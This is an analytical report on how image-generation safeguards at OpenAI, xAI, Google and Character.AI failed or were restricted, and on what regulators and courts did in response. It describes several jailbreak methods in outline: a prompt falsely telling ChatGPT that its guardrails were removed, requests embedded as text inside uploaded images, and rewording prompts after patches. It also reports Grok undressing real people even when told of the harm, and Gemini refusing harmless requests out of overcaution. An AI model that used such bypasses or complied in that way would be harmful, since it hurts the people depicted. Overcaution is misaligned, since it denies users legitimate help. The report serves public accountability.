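An adaptive test is a poor way to compare versions of a model because the attacker can change too. White Circle's program can start a new search with strategies from an earlier one. Results also vary by chance, and the program's runs against one unchanged test system ended with success rates between 3.7% and 5.6%. The rise from 3.3% to 7.8% is larger than that spread, but it does not prove that OpenAI's filters got worse.

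OpenAI's fixed set is better for checking whether an update broke something, while White Circle's search is better for estimating what a patient attacker can get. The search result for Flare is discouraging, because if 7.8% of an attacker's prompts work, 50 prompts will yield about four successes.

### Mindgard's altered prompt

In early May 2026 Mindgard, a British company that sells security testing for AI systems, examined a prompt that had gone viral for making ChatGPT draw uncanny pictures. According to Mindgard's *ChatGPT Produces Snuff, Grok Produces Penthouse*, its researchers got scenes of torture, killing and sexual abuse by changing a word or two.

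The prompt did not ask for those things. The News International's *ChatGPT safety concerns grow over sexual, violent images created with simple prompts* (2026) quotes the researchers' description of "small and innocent-looking instructions". That wording is a little generous, because by Mindgard's own account the prompt also told the model that its guardrails were gone and that it could draw without restriction. Still, an input check for forbidden subjects would have found none.

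The output check should have been easier, since a mutilated body is visible in the finished picture. It is unclear why it failed. OpenAI trains its safety model to reason about the intent behind a prompt as well as its content policies, so the false premise that led the image model to produce the picture may also have led the monitor to allow it. That would be a drawback of a filter that considers context. A simple gore detector would avoid this problem because it doesn't process the user's story.

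Mindgard reported the problem to OpenAI in May and apparently got no answer, according to Malwarebytes' *ChatGPT produced graphic violent images that shocked researchers* (2026). After the BBC took up the story in June, OpenAI told the broadcaster that it had "introduced additional safeguards against this type of prompt".

Mindgard then tested ChatGPT again and found that a slightly different version of the prompt still worked. It concluded that OpenAI had added a simple classifier without changing the model's underlying tendencies. This is a guess, since Mindgard cannot see inside OpenAI's systems, but it fits what happened and White Circle's finding that a strategy can produce new prompts after the old ones stop working.

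A few months earlier, on 1 January, Mindgard discovered another way to get sexualised pictures of invented and real people from ChatGPT. Mindgard reported it to OpenAI on 28 January and published its findings on 19 February, according to its *OpenAI ChatGPT Content Safety Explicit Image Bypass* (2026). OpenAI announced a fix, but Mindgard got round it by adjusting the prompt, according to Malwarebytes.

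Rumman Chowdhury of Humane Intelligence, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, called the situation a "cat-and-mouse game" in TechCentral.ie's *Vulnerability in ChatGPT makes violent and explicit images possible*. Narrow fixes are still worth making because most people who use a viral prompt copy it from someone else, and many will give up when it stops working. But they do little against someone who understands why the prompt worked.

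Mindgard argues that companies cannot train a model on offensive pictures and expect guardrails to keep that material from resurfacing. OpenAI says it filters explicit material out of its training data. The generated pictures suggest that either the filtering was incomplete or the model could assemble such scenes from milder ones, but they don't show which.

Mindgard found on 11 June that the prompt also worked on Grok. It reported this to xAI the next day and received only an automated reply. Grok's pictures looked more like horror films and magazine shoots, while ChatGPT's resembled crime scene photographs. Grok repeatedly refused the prompt when reporters tried it for Axios' *Grok jailbreak creates sexual, violent images* (2026). Mindgard replied that repeated attempts can eventually succeed, and it had shared a video of the jailbreak working the previous weekend.

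The refusals Axios received don't contradict Mindgard's video. If a prompt works one time in ten, a reporter who tries it five times has a 59% chance of getting only refusals. A company that tries a reported prompt a few times could therefore see it fail and wrongly conclude there is nothing to fix.

### Requests and instructions inside pictures

Mindgard's prompt was typed, so a text filter could check it. A user can also put the request in a picture, where a search of typed words for suspicious phrases won't find it. OpenAI tested for this in 2023, when it gave GPT-4 the ability to read images, by turning known text jailbreaks into screenshots and checking whether the model would follow them.

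Pictures were once mainly a way to get a written answer from a chatbot. Image editors have broadened the problem, because a user can upload a photograph with instructions drawn on it and get an altered photograph back. Researchers tested this in 2026 with 1,054 pictures covering 15 kinds of risk. Their attacks succeeded up to 80.9% of the time on Nano Banana Pro and 70.1% on GPT-Image-1.5. On a subset of the tests, both models rejected most of the harmful requests when given them as text.

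AI models judged those results, so the percentages are open to the same doubt as those from the earlier attacks on DALL·E 3. The gap between text and pictures is more convincing than either percentage, because a judge that labeled outputs harmful too readily should have inflated both. Google and OpenAI have since released newer models. OpenAI's combined analysis of prompts and uploaded pictures is aimed at part of this problem, but its benefit is still unproven.

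Generated images can also contain harmful text, such as instructions for a crime on a classroom whiteboard. In *Reading Between the Pixels*, Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026) tested whether image models would write such text. They made 100 malicious requests, first directly and then through an attack that revised its prompt up to twice.

| Image model | Direct request | With the attack |
|---|---|---|
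| Nano Banana 2 | 24% | 62% |
| Nano Banana Pro | 21% | 68% |
| GPT Image 1.5 | 21% | 58% |

The results for direct requests are more worrying, because more than one in five worked without any disguise. This suggests that these models' safeguards did little to check what the writing in a picture meant. GPT-4o judged the results and agreed with three human volunteers 92.5% of the time, so the judging seems much more reliable here than in the nudity tests. But a judge can rate instructions as harmful even if they would not help anyone carry out a crime.

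Adding a separate image filter, LlavaGuard, lowered the attack's success rate on Nano Banana Pro only from 68% to 65%. Ying and colleagues got better results with a language model that checked each prompt for a hidden purpose. It stopped 64 of 100 attacks and wrongly blocked four of 200 harmless prompts. A filter that read the text in the finished image might catch more attacks, since the instructions must be legible to be useful. OpenAI has checked pictures for dangerous biological information since Images 2.0, which is newer than the models in this test.

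### A hijab and a dress

In most of these tests, the safeguards failed to stop pictures that broke the companies' rules. In a test the Guardian published on 1 October 2026, its reporter Johana Bhuiyan asked four assistants to remove the hijab from a picture of a woman. Some of them seem to have followed their rules and still done something many people would object to.

ChatGPT and Grok removed a woman's head covering from a picture at a reporter's request, according to SmarterArticles' *Unveiled by a Prompt* (2026). ChatGPT also removed a Sikh man's turban and a nun's habit. Gemini first refused, saying it could not remove clothing or head coverings without the person's consent, but it showed the woman's hair when the reporter asked for a more "western" look. Claude, which cannot produce or alter pictures, replied that it would have refused anyway.

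The reporter then asked ChatGPT and Grok to remove a woman's dress, and both refused. ChatGPT's explanation was that taking off the dress would leave the woman's body exposed, whereas the hijab only covered her head. It later acknowledged that showing the hair of a woman who wears a hijab can seriously violate her privacy or religious practice.

ChatGPT's explanation indicates that the problem was the model's rule, not detection. The model identified the garment, interpreted the request correctly and could describe the harm. But its rule distinguished only between edits that expose the body and edits that don't, and it treated removing a hijab as one that doesn't. A more accurate classifier would not help, because it would apply the same rule more consistently. OpenAI's tests would also miss the problem, because they count a picture as unsafe if it violates the policy, and a picture of the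 woman without her hijab probably would not.

Gemini's failure was different. Its stated reason for refusing applied to head coverings, so the rule, as Gemini described it, was adequate, but Gemini failed to apply it when the reporter reworded the request. Google would need to make Gemini refuse reworded requests more reliably, while OpenAI and xAI would first have to decide what their rule should be.

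SmarterArticles traces the line to the laws and platform rules against non-consensual intimate imagery, from which AI companies borrowed their categories. Those rules grew out of campaigns against so-called revenge porn, so they concentrate on nudity and sex. The companies also have broader rules that might apply, such as Google's ban on harassment and violations of privacy. But whether an edit is harassment depends on whose picture it is and what the user plans to do with it, while a model can detect bare skin from the picture alone.

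The Guardian's test used an AI-generated picture of a woman, so it harmed nobody, and it tried too few requests to give a failure rate. But real people do face this danger. In September Julien Odoul, a French politician from the National Rally, had posted an AI-edited photograph of a woman crossing a street. The edit replaced her headscarf and long dress with uncovered hair, a sleeveless top and trousers. The woman was not a public figure, and Sabrina Sebaihi, a Green member of parliament, filed a complaint with the Paris prosecutor. The new clothes would have been unremarkable on someone who had chosen to wear them, so a check of the finished image alone would have found nothing to flag.

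A rule against removing religious dress would block some harmless requests. A woman who wears a hijab might want to try out a haircut on her own photograph, and an assistant can't easily tell whether she or a stranger uploaded it. A film student might need to change an actor's costume. The ban on removing dresses must also block some harmless requests, and the companies evidently think it is worthwhile anyway. They could reasonably decide the same about hijabs and turbans in photographs of real people, and allow the edit for drawings and invented characters.

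## Grok and the sexualised edits of real people

Around the turn of 2026, users of the social network X used Grok to undress real women and children in photographs, and Grok posted many of the results publicly. Elon Musk's companies X and xAI announced three restrictions within a week. Reporters with ordinary accounts soon found that people could still make the same kind of picture in other ways. The Guardian's test used a woman who did not exist.

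### An image editor inside a social network

In December 2025 xAI gave every Grok user tools for making and editing images, according to a lawsuit by Virginia's attorney general described in *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images made with AI* (Rankin, 2026). People could use these tools on Grok's own app and website, or on X, where they could tag the Grok account in a post and it would reply publicly with the picture. Images on X also had an "Edit image" button that worked on other people's photographs.

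Grok was unusual because it posted its images in public replies, whereas most sites that produce fake nudes leave the user to spread them. Researchers called the scale unprecedented for this reason, according to Nolan (2026), in *Lawmakers and victims criticize the choice to limit Grok's AI image generation*. One victim, Ashley St. Clair, a conservative commentator and the mother of one of Musk's children, told Nolan that users had turned photographs from her profile into explicit pictures, including some that showed her as a minor. Many victims said that X had not answered their reports and that the images stayed online.

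Grok had some safeguards, but they were weak. Virginia's lawsuit quotes xAI's published system prompt, which told Grok to "assume good intent" and said that words such as "teenage" or "girl" did not necessarily mean someone was underage. Assuming good intent works badly when a user asks to edit a photograph of a stranger, because the person who could be harmed isn't in the conversation and can't object, though it is reasonable for a question about medicine, for example. Grok also had a "spicy mode" for explicit content, so nudity was not banned outright.

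xAI had few people working on safety. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) notes that the team responsible for preventing major harms reportedly had two or three people for most of 2025, and compares this with an estimated 83.5 million monthly users at the end of the year. CNN reported that in the weeks before the scandal, Musk had complained about the image tool's guardrails at a meeting and three senior members of xAI's safety team had left, including the head of product safety.

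Vergnolle also looked at the annual risk assessments that the EU's Digital Services Act requires from X. X had produced three, and none mentioned Grok. One classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item".

### How many images

The best-known estimate comes from Genevieve Oh, a deepfake researcher. She analysed the images that the Grok account posted to X over 24 hours and counted about 6,700 an hour that were sexually suggestive or "nudifying". These made up 85% of everything the account generated. The five other leading websites for sexualised deepfakes averaged 79 new undressing images an hour in the same period.

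At that rate, the account would have posted about 160,000 such images in a day. The 85% figure means that, at least on that day, users mainly used the public feature to undress people.

Oh's count covers a single day at the height of the trend, so extrapolating it to a month would probably give far too high a total. It also leaves out pictures people made privately in the app or on the website. The comparison with other sites is not quite fair, because Grok's figure includes suggestive pictures and the figure for the others seems to include only undressing. But even if half of Grok's pictures were only suggestive, the account would still have produced about 40 times as many undressing pictures as the average rival.

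Vergnolle reports at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse material, a figure she takes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group. She does not explain how the group arrived at it or what period it covers, so readers cannot turn it into a rate or compare it with Oh's count. The group's headline refers to "sexualized images", which may be broader than the legal category.

### One entrance out of several

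The first restriction appeared overnight on 8–9 January. When someone without a subscription asked the Grok account for a picture, it replied that image generation and editing were "currently limited to paying subscribers" and linked to the sign-up page.

CNN tried other ways to use the feature and found that the limit applied only to replies by the Grok account. Anyone could still press the edit button on a photograph on X, and the app and website still generated images and video for free. Early reports had taken the limit at face value, and Nolan wrote on 9 January that the vast majority of users had lost access to the feature.

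X had restricted only one of the ways to reach the image editor, so a user who was refused there could get around the restriction by using a different button, without a clever prompt. A check on the finished picture, like OpenAI's output check, could have covered every route that used the same image model.

Making the public route harder to use could still reduce harm, even if people generated as many pictures as before. A picture in a public reply reaches the victim's followers and colleagues, and may humiliate her more than one that stays on a stranger's phone. But X presented the change as a limit on image generation, and it didn't limit most of the routes for generating images.

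### Payment as a way to identify people

A few days later, on 14 January, X argued in a statement that the paid limit would help hold people accountable if they used the Grok account to break the law or X's rules. Musk had already said that anyone who made illegal content with Grok would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it.

Limiting the feature to paying subscribers makes some sense. A subscriber usually leaves a name and card details, which the police can ask for, so some people who would misuse an anonymous free account might hesitate. Since most users don't pay, the limit also reduces the number of people who can use the feature.

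Henry Ajder, a British expert on deepfakes, was not convinced. He told Nolan that people can easily give false information and use temporary payment methods. More fundamentally, he said, identification helps only after someone has made the picture and does not change what the model will produce. St. Clair said that many of the accounts targeting her already belonged to verified users, who pay about $8 a month. If so, having their details on file did not deter them, which is direct evidence against X's argument, though from only one victim.

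Others objected to X charging for the feature. A spokesperson for the British prime minister said that X had turned the creation of unlawful images "into a premium service", and the government called the move insulting to victims. Virginia similarly argues in its lawsuit that the change "simply made that generation profitable". The size of any profit is unclear because a subscription to X includes other features and X has not said how many people signed up for this one. Virginia wants a court to make the companies hand over any gains from the alleged violations, so a figure may emerge at trial.

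xAI has since tried to hold some users accountable. In July it sued Terry Harwood, a South Carolina man, alleging that he had used Grok to create child sexual abuse material. Stanciuc (2026), in *xAI’s first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible*, describes it as apparently the first case by an AI company against a user over what its own system produced. Police had already arrested Harwood earlier in the year on charges of sexually exploiting minors, so the suit does not show that payment details led anyone to him. xAI has also begun suing other users. But when one account can post 160,000 sexualised images in a day, even dozens of lawsuits would reach very few of the people responsible.

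Restricting the feature to paying users may therefore help investigators, but it is a weak barrier because an abuser who is willing to pay can still get the same picture.

### The ban on revealing clothing

In the same statement on 14 January, X said it had taken technical measures to stop the Grok account from editing images of real people to put them in revealing clothing such as bikinis and underwear. Unlike the paid limit, this restriction applied to subscribers too.

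The Associated Press found the next morning that free users could still edit images with the button on X, as well as in the app and on the website (Kurtenbach, 2026, *Grok blocked from undressing images with AI in places where it's illegal*). The tool also generated pictures of people in bikinis for a free account in California.

Other checks on 15 January had similar results, according to Matthews (2026). The Washington Times found that the edit button still worked for free users that afternoon. Staff at The Verge could still make edits that undressed people, including one that put Musk in a bikini. Paul Bouchaud of the nonprofit AI Forensics said he could upload a photograph to Grok's website and have it put the person in a bikini. He said the site also produced photorealistic nudity that Grok on X would not.

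An edit button that works for free users contradicts the paid limit, but it doesn't show that the button would undress anyone. The Verge's test and Bouchaud's do show that. Some of the failures may have happened because X, which announced the change on Wednesday evening, had not finished introducing it by Thursday.

The wording of X's statement suggests a less innocent explanation. X promised only that "the Grok account" would refuse these edits and did not mention the separate website. Bouchaud's bikini picture therefore did not break the promise, although many readers would have understood the promise more broadly.

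### A block that follows local law

Third, X said it would block all users from generating images of real people in bikinis, underwear and similar clothing in countries where such images are illegal. The block covered the Grok account and the Grok chatbot inside X, but again not the separate Grok app and website.

Headlines often merged the country-based block on generating images with the ban on edits. The ban had no geographical limit, whereas the block depended on the user's location and the law there. The Associated Press's bikini pictures from California are therefore weak evidence that the block failed, since a picture of an adult in a bikini may not have been illegal in California.

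A restriction that follows the law has the same gaps as the law. For example, Ofcom (2026), Britain's online safety regulator, explained on 3 February that sharing an intimate image of someone without consent, including an AI-generated one, was already a crime. Creating or requesting such an image would become unlawful only on 6 February. Someone in Britain who made such a picture of an adult in mid-January and kept it private may therefore have broken no law, and X could have read its rule as allowing it.

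The user's location is also a poor guide to who gets hurt. If someone in a country without such a law uses Grok to digitally undress a photo of a woman in London and posts the result, she and everyone she knows can see it. To protect her, X would have had to consider where she lived, which it often wouldn't know. Users can also hide their own location with a VPN, a service that routes their connection through another country.

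In *Grok Restricts Undressing Features But Only Where It Is Deemed Illegal*, SWGfL, a British online safety charity, welcomed the measures but complained that victims still had to rely on a platform's goodwill and that the protection had come after the abuse.

### What later tests found

Reuters' *Elon Musk's Grok still produces sexualised images at times*, from early February, is the most useful follow-up because its reporters ran a planned series of prompts. Nine reporters gave Grok photographs and asked for sexualised versions, framing the requests as real cases of abuse. They found that the public Grok account was no longer producing as many sexualised images, but the chatbot still complied with their requests.

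Malwarebytes reports that Grok produced sexualised images for 45 of the reporters' 55 prompts (82%) in the first round. In 31 of those 45 cases, the reporters had told Grok that the person was vulnerable or would be humiliated. Five days later they tried again, and Grok complied with 29 of 43 prompts (67%). With so few prompts, the fall could easily be due to chance.

We can't tell whether the warnings made Grok any less likely to comply, because we don't know how many of the refused prompts also contained them. But they didn't make Grok refuse reliably, and this can't have been a failure to detect the harm, because the reporters had described it in their prompts.

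Models from OpenAI, Google and Meta refused the same prompts, which supports Virginia's claim that xAI had left out safeguards that were normal in the industry. White Circle and Mindgard showed that those companies' filters fail too, but White Circle had to search through thousands of attempts to find prompts that worked, while the Reuters reporters usually got what they wanted from Grok by asking directly.

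In June, WIRED found dozens of sexual deepfakes of celebrities and of an elected American politician on Grok's website, according to Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026). Guides to bypassing the restrictions were circulating openly. The company had not found and removed the images, which would have been easier than predicting new prompts. Some of them may have been older, so they don't prove that Grok was still making such images in June.

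| When (2026) | Reported by | Replies by the Grok account | "Edit image" button on X | Chatbot, app or website |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 January | CNN | Subscribers only | Free for anyone | Free for anyone |
| 15 January | Kurtenbach | Not reported | Free for anyone | Free for anyone; bikini pictures from a free account |
| 15 January | Matthews | Not reported | Free for anyone | Bikini edit worked on the website |
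| Early February | Reuters | Flood of images had ended | Not reported | Chatbot complied with most prompts |
| June | Clubic | Not reported | Not reported | Dozens of sexual deepfakes still on the website |

Only the first column shows a gap that narrowed by a known date. None of these checks establishes whether or when X closed the edit button to free users. Mindgard's jailbreak still worked on Grok in June. In October, Grok refused at least one blunt request, when a Guardian reporter asked it to remove a woman's dress.

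The best official evidence may come from a test by Ofcom. In February it announced that it would test X and Grok through March, using accounts and devices it controlled, according to Digital Policy Alert, which tracks regulation. Ofcom's October update on its case does not include the results.

### Bans and investigations

In January, Malaysia and Indonesia became the first countries to block Grok, and the Philippines prepared to follow. A national block is crude because it also takes away the chatbot's harmless uses, but it doesn't depend on X choosing the right button to restrict. X announced its two stricter measures a few days after the first blocks, while investigations were under way elsewhere, so it is hard to say which pressure mattered most.

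The investigations have been much slower. Ofcom contacted X on 5 January and opened a formal case a week later, but its powers were limited. Britain's Online Safety Act covers search services, pornography and services where users share content with each other. It generally doesn't cover a picture that a chatbot makes for one person without searching the web, unless the picture is pornographic. Ofcom could therefore investigate the spread of pictures on X, but it said it could not investigate the creation of illegal images by the standalone Grok service, which X's restrictions had also left out.

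The Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces British data protection law, announced an investigation into both X and xAI on 3 February. It is examining whether Grok had adequate safeguards against harmful images made from people's personal data.

Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) reports that the regulator had not issued even a provisional decision in the main case by mid-October. Ofcom had found that some unverified accounts could see pornography on X that should have been behind an age check. X fixed this problem, which was not directly related to the reports about Grok. Ofcom then set aside the parts of the case about protecting children from harmful content, without reaching a finding, to concentrate on illegal content, including sexual abuse material and intimate images. If it finds a violation, it can fine X up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide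 revenue, whichever is greater.

The European Commission ordered X on 8 January to preserve its documents about Grok and opened an investigation on 26 January. By early December it had not announced a result. Cook and Chan (2026) explain in *EU vows to defend its stand against X* that the Commission's fine of 120 million euros against X, imposed in late 2025, was for other breaches, including misleading blue checkmarks. X is challenging that fine in court with the American government's support.

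Vergnolle thinks the Grok case should be easier than most for the Commission, because nobody seriously disputes that sexual images of children are illegal. Much of the case may depend on whether Grok counts as part of X. She argues that Grok is either part of X's service or a closely related system, depending on the version, so X should have included it in its risk reports. If the Commission disagrees, a platform could avoid assessing a risky feature by putting it in a separate company.

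California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation on 14 January. There had been no update by late November, according to *Two States File Lawsuits Against X and SpaceX Over Sexualized Images* (Barmann, 2026).

### Lawsuits against the company

While regulators gathered evidence, three teenagers in Tennessee filed a class action in March. A claim at the High Court in London will test whether xAI is responsible for what its users make. By June SpaceX, which now owns both X and xAI, was telling potential investors in a filing that Grok's legal risks could cost the equivalent of more than 460 million euros, according to Clubic. The filing is a better guide than the company's public statements to how seriously it takes these cases, because a company can be penalised for hiding a known risk from investors.

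Virginia and Oregon sued on 23 November under consumer protection law, so their cases do not rely only on the argument that the pictures were illegal. Virginia also accuses the companies of misleading the public, for example by announcing in January that Grok would no longer edit real people into revealing clothes when users could still make such images through the app and website. It wants $2,500 for each wilful violation, with the number of violations to be decided at trial.

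This approach may avoid a difficult legal question. Section 230 of the US Communications Decency Act generally protects online services from liability for what their users post. Riana Pfefferkorn of Stanford University told Nolan that liability for AI-generated images is murky because the platform generates the picture. A false statement about safeguards is much more clearly the company's own. The reporters' checks from January are therefore valuable as evidence, and both states' lawsuits draw heavily on news reports.

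The company, which has renamed xAI as SpaceX Super Intelligence, replied that such images have no place on X or in Grok. It said it had acted promptly when "bad actors" found ways to misuse the tool, and that it takes action against accounts and informs the police. "Bad actors" describes Harwood's alleged conduct better than the events of January, because someone who types an ordinary request and gets a photograph edited to undress a person did not need to bypass any safeguard.

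### Laws against tools that undress people

Most laws on intimate images punish the person who makes or shares them. Minnesota passed a law in May 2026 that also makes the toolmaker responsible. It bars websites, software developers and others from letting users create realistic images that show an intimate body part of an identifiable person when the original photograph did not. Each violation can cost $500,000. The law took effect on 1 August.

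xAI sued on 27 July. Levy and Ortutay (2026), in *Elon Musk's xAI sues Minnesota*, report its objections. The company accepts that the state has an interest in banning the distribution of such images without consent. But it argues that this law goes much further and violates the right to free speech. The law covers pictures to which the person consented, and even pictures that people make of themselves. It also has no "safe harbor" for a company that tries in good faith to prevent misuse and sometimes fails.

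The point about safe harbour is a serious one, because no image filter is perfect. If people in Minnesota asked an image service for 100,000 forbidden edits in a year and its safeguards stopped 99.9% of them, the remaining 100 could cost the company $50 million. A careful company would face a smaller bill than a careless one, but the bill would still be very large, and the company might withdraw the feature altogether. xAI told the court that it would suspend features for users in Minnesota.

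Minnesota has a good answer on consent. A model can't verify that the person in a photograph agreed to the edit, so if the law made an exception for consent, a user could get past the safeguard by falsely claiming to have it. The law would block some harmless pictures, but few people need a general chatbot to make a realistic nude of an identifiable person. A defence for companies with strong, independently tested safeguards would address most of the other objection without exempting companies that made little effort.

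The courts have not yet decided who is right. According to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*, a federal judge refused on 4 September to suspend the law, mainly because xAI had waited almost three months to challenge it and had not shown irreparable harm. He did not rule on whether the law was likely to be constitutional. On 2 October an appeals court put the law on hold while the case continues, according to MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026). xAI told that court that Grok has "rigorous protections" against undressing real people, but this is consistent with its fear of fines only if the protections sometimes fail.

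Britain has planned a narrower law. Ministers told Parliament in January that their ban on undressing apps would cover only apps made primarily for that purpose. SWGfL called this a loophole, because a service could include the same feature among other tools. The loophole would most obviously benefit Grok, which also answers questions and generates other kinds of images. Minnesota's law avoids that problem because it applies based on what a tool lets people do, but this also exposes every general image editor to fines.

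The EU's ban on undressing tools took effect in the first week of December. Vergnolle doubts that more rules are the best remedy while the Commission has yet to enforce the existing ones against X. But a ban on a particular kind of tool gives a regulator something more definite to prove than the Digital Services Act does. The Act requires a platform to assess and reduce risks, which leaves room for years of argument about whether it did enough. A ban must also be enforced, however, and the case that prompted much of the alarm was still undecided when the ban took effect.

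## Features withdrawn by Google and Character.AI

X restricted Grok's image editor one access route at a time, while Google and Character.AI made broader cuts. Google stopped Gemini from drawing any people, and Character.AI ended open-ended chats for users under 18. A broad cut leaves fewer ways around it but takes the feature away from people who were using it harmlessly. An age limit also works only if the company knows how old its users are.

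### Gemini's pause on pictures of people

Google added an image generator to its Gemini app in early February 2024. Within three weeks, users were posting pictures in which Gemini had given historical figures, such as German soldiers of the Second World War, the wrong race. *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch* (Morris, 2024) reports that critics, including Elon Musk, called the company "woke". On 22 February, Google paused Gemini's ability to generate images of people.

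Raghavan (2024) explained the mistake on Google's behalf in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*. The company had tuned Gemini to avoid the failures of earlier image generators, such as violent or sexual pictures of real people, and to show a range of people when a user asked for, say, someone walking a dog. The tuning did not account for requests where a range was plainly wrong. Gemini had also become much more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless prompts. NPR (2024) reported that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told staff the results were "completely unacceptable".

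Google withdrew the feature because a safeguard had misfired, not because people were misusing it. Checking the output would have helped little, because a picture of an Asian woman in a uniform is harmless and is wrong only as an answer to a request for a German soldier in 1943. Google could have blocked only historical requests, but it would have had to recognise them all, and the excessive refusals would have remained. Pausing all pictures of people was easier to get right, but it also blocked harmless requests, such as a cartoon of someone's grandmother for a birthday card.

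The pause lasted about six months. In late August, Google announced in *New in Gemini* that Gemini would again generate images of people, using a new model, Imagen 3. Subscribers to Gemini Advanced and the business versions got early access, starting in English. Google still ruled out photorealistic pictures of identifiable individuals, any depiction of minors, and excessively gory, violent or sexual scenes.

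Users who didn't pay waited longer. They received Imagen 3 in October, but Android Authority's *I tested Google's fancy image generator and quickly found its limits* (2024), published on 6 November, reported that a free account still could not generate any images of people, more than eight months after the feature was withdrawn.

Google released the feature to subscribers first, which let it look for mistakes among a smaller group of users. That is a better reason for a paid limit than the one X gave for Grok, because it doesn't depend on payment deterring anyone. Google also said it had improved its tests and red teaming, but its announcement gave no error rates, so outsiders could not judge how much better the new version was. The restriction was a product setting that Google could change at will. The Guardian's test with a hijab showed that Gemini was editing pictures of people by 2026.

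### Character.AI's ban on chats for minors

Character.AI lets people talk, by text or voice, with invented characters, many of them made by other users. It was popular with teenagers, and the company described it as safe for users aged 13 and over.

In October 2024 Megan Garcia, a mother in Florida, sued Character.AI over the death of her son, Sewell Setzer III, who died by suicide at 14 after months of intimate conversations with the company's characters. Garcia argued that the conversations amounted to grooming and sexual abuse and had caused his death. She also sued the company's two founders and Google, its financial backer, according to *We Investigated Character.AI and Found a Horror Show. Now It's Bankrupt* (Harrison Dupré, 2026). More families sued over the following year, and Character.AI settled several of the cases in 2026.

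The company's filters were not working well at the time. Shortly after Garcia sued, Harrison Dupré's publication, Futurism, found many characters devoted to suicide. Some were described as experts in prevention but romanticised suicide in conversation. One discouraged the reporters from contacting a crisis line.

On 29 October 2025 Character.AI announced that users under 18 would lose open-ended chats by 25 November. Nolan (2025) reported that they could chat for up to two hours a day until then. The change affected about 10% of the company's 20 million users.

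In a statement quoted by SiliconANGLE (2025), Character.AI explained that it had not relied on better filters because of concerns about how open-ended chat might affect teenagers "even when content controls work perfectly". This is a strong argument for withdrawing the feature, because a teenager can become dependent on a character without any single message breaking a rule. OpenAI faces the same difficulty with emotional reliance on ChatGPT.

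The company also had self-interested reasons for the ban. It was facing lawsuits and questions from regulators, and Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal had announced a bill on the subject the day before. Child safety advocates praised the ban, but Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025) reported doubts about the planned age checks and about whether the ban would address the wider harms of chatbots.

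Teenagers could still use the characters to make videos, stories and streams. Stories give users less opportunity to confide in a character than open-ended chat does, so they should reduce the risk of dependence, but Character.AI has not published a comparison of the two.

### Minors who may have stayed

Character.AI could enforce the ban only on users it identified as minors. On the day the ban took effect, the company was running its new age checks only in the United States, according to PiunikaWeb (2025). A 15-year-old in another country who had given a false date of birth would not have faced the new checks. eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator, reports that Character.AI extended them to Australian users in early 2026.

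The number of minors who kept chatting is unknown. A figure from the company's later bankruptcy puts the number of its American accounts registered to minors at 2.1 million, but this leaves out minors registered as adults, who are the most likely to have got past the ban. The company can easily restrict the accounts in that count, and many may be inactive.

*Meta Tested ChatGPT, Gemini on High-Risk Teen Prompts* (Ticong, 2026) reports that Meta's contractors used fake teenage accounts to try high-risk prompts on Character.AI, ChatGPT and Gemini. It is unclear whether the tests took place before or after the ban, so they can't show whether the ban worked.

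An audit of popular chatbots in December 2025 and January 2026 found that they estimated users' ages correctly 93% to 99% of the time when users gave explicit indications of their age, but none blocked the users they had identified as children.

### How companies estimate age

Character.AI first guesses a user's age from login information, activity on the platform and signals from other companies. If that isn't enough, the user may have to prove their age through Persona, an identity verification company.

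OpenAI began introducing a similar system in January 2026. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) lists signals including the account's age, the times of day when the person is active, changes in their use over time, and the age they gave. If the model predicts that someone is under 18, or isn't confident, ChatGPT applies extra protections that reduce exposure to gore, depictions of self-harm, dangerous challenges, and sexual, romantic or violent role play. An adult given these protections by mistake can regain full access with a selfie.

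Character.AI and OpenAI use similar age estimates, but Character.AI takes its main feature away from teenagers, while OpenAI gives them a chatbot that is meant to be safer. According to the *Age Assurance Online Technical Assessment Report* (2026) from the Knight-Georgetown Institute, a research centre on technology policy, minors may have less reason to get round an age check if the safer version doesn't spoil their experience, and more reason if the check blocks something they want. Teenagers may therefore try to cheat OpenAI's check less often, even if its age estimates are no better than Character.AI's.

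A safer version of a chatbot for teenagers also needs safeguards that work. OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens in August 2026, and the watchdog group Common Sense Media found that most of its special safeguards failed, according to *ChatGPT for Teens has special safeguards* (Chatterjee, 2026). The chatbot talked to teenagers like a friend and did not alert parents when users discussed self-harm and suicide. The group recommended that nobody under 18 use it. Even perfect age prediction would not fix these failures, because it would only send more teenagers to a version in which most of the safeguards don't work.

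### Published error rates

OpenAI's announcement does not include an error rate. According to a Wall Street Journal report summarised by The Decoder, OpenAI's system had classified about 12% of minors as adults. This is the best-known figure, but it comes from one point in the system's development, and OpenAI may have improved the system since.

If the 12% rate still applied, 120,000 of every million teenagers would get the adult version of ChatGPT. At the same rate, about 240,000 of Character.AI's two million minors would have kept access to open-ended chats, though Character.AI uses a different system, which could be better or worse.

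A company can lower this rate by treating more uncertain cases as minors, but it will then misclassify more adults. Take an invented service with 900,000 adults and 100,000 minors:

| Setting | Minors treated as adults | Adults treated as minors |
|---|---|---|
| Lenient: misses 12% of minors, misplaces 2% of adults | 12,000 | 18,000 |
| Strict: misses 4% of minors, misplaces 10% of adults | 4,000 | 90,000 |

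The strict setting catches 8,000 more minors but inconveniences 72,000 more adults by classifying them as minors. Without knowing what share of adults OpenAI misclassifies, nobody outside the company can tell how it has balanced catching minors against inconveniencing adults.

A selfie gives the company more evidence, but it can't show whether someone has just turned 18. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested face-based age estimation in 2024 and reported an average error of 3.1 years on one set of photographs, down from 4.3 years in 2014. With an error of that size, a service can easily tell a 12-year-old from a 30-year-old, but it is very hard to tell 17 from 18. The algorithms also generally made larger errors on women's faces. A service can let fewer minors through by asking everyone who looks younger than, say, 25 for an identity document, but then many young adults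 have to produce one.

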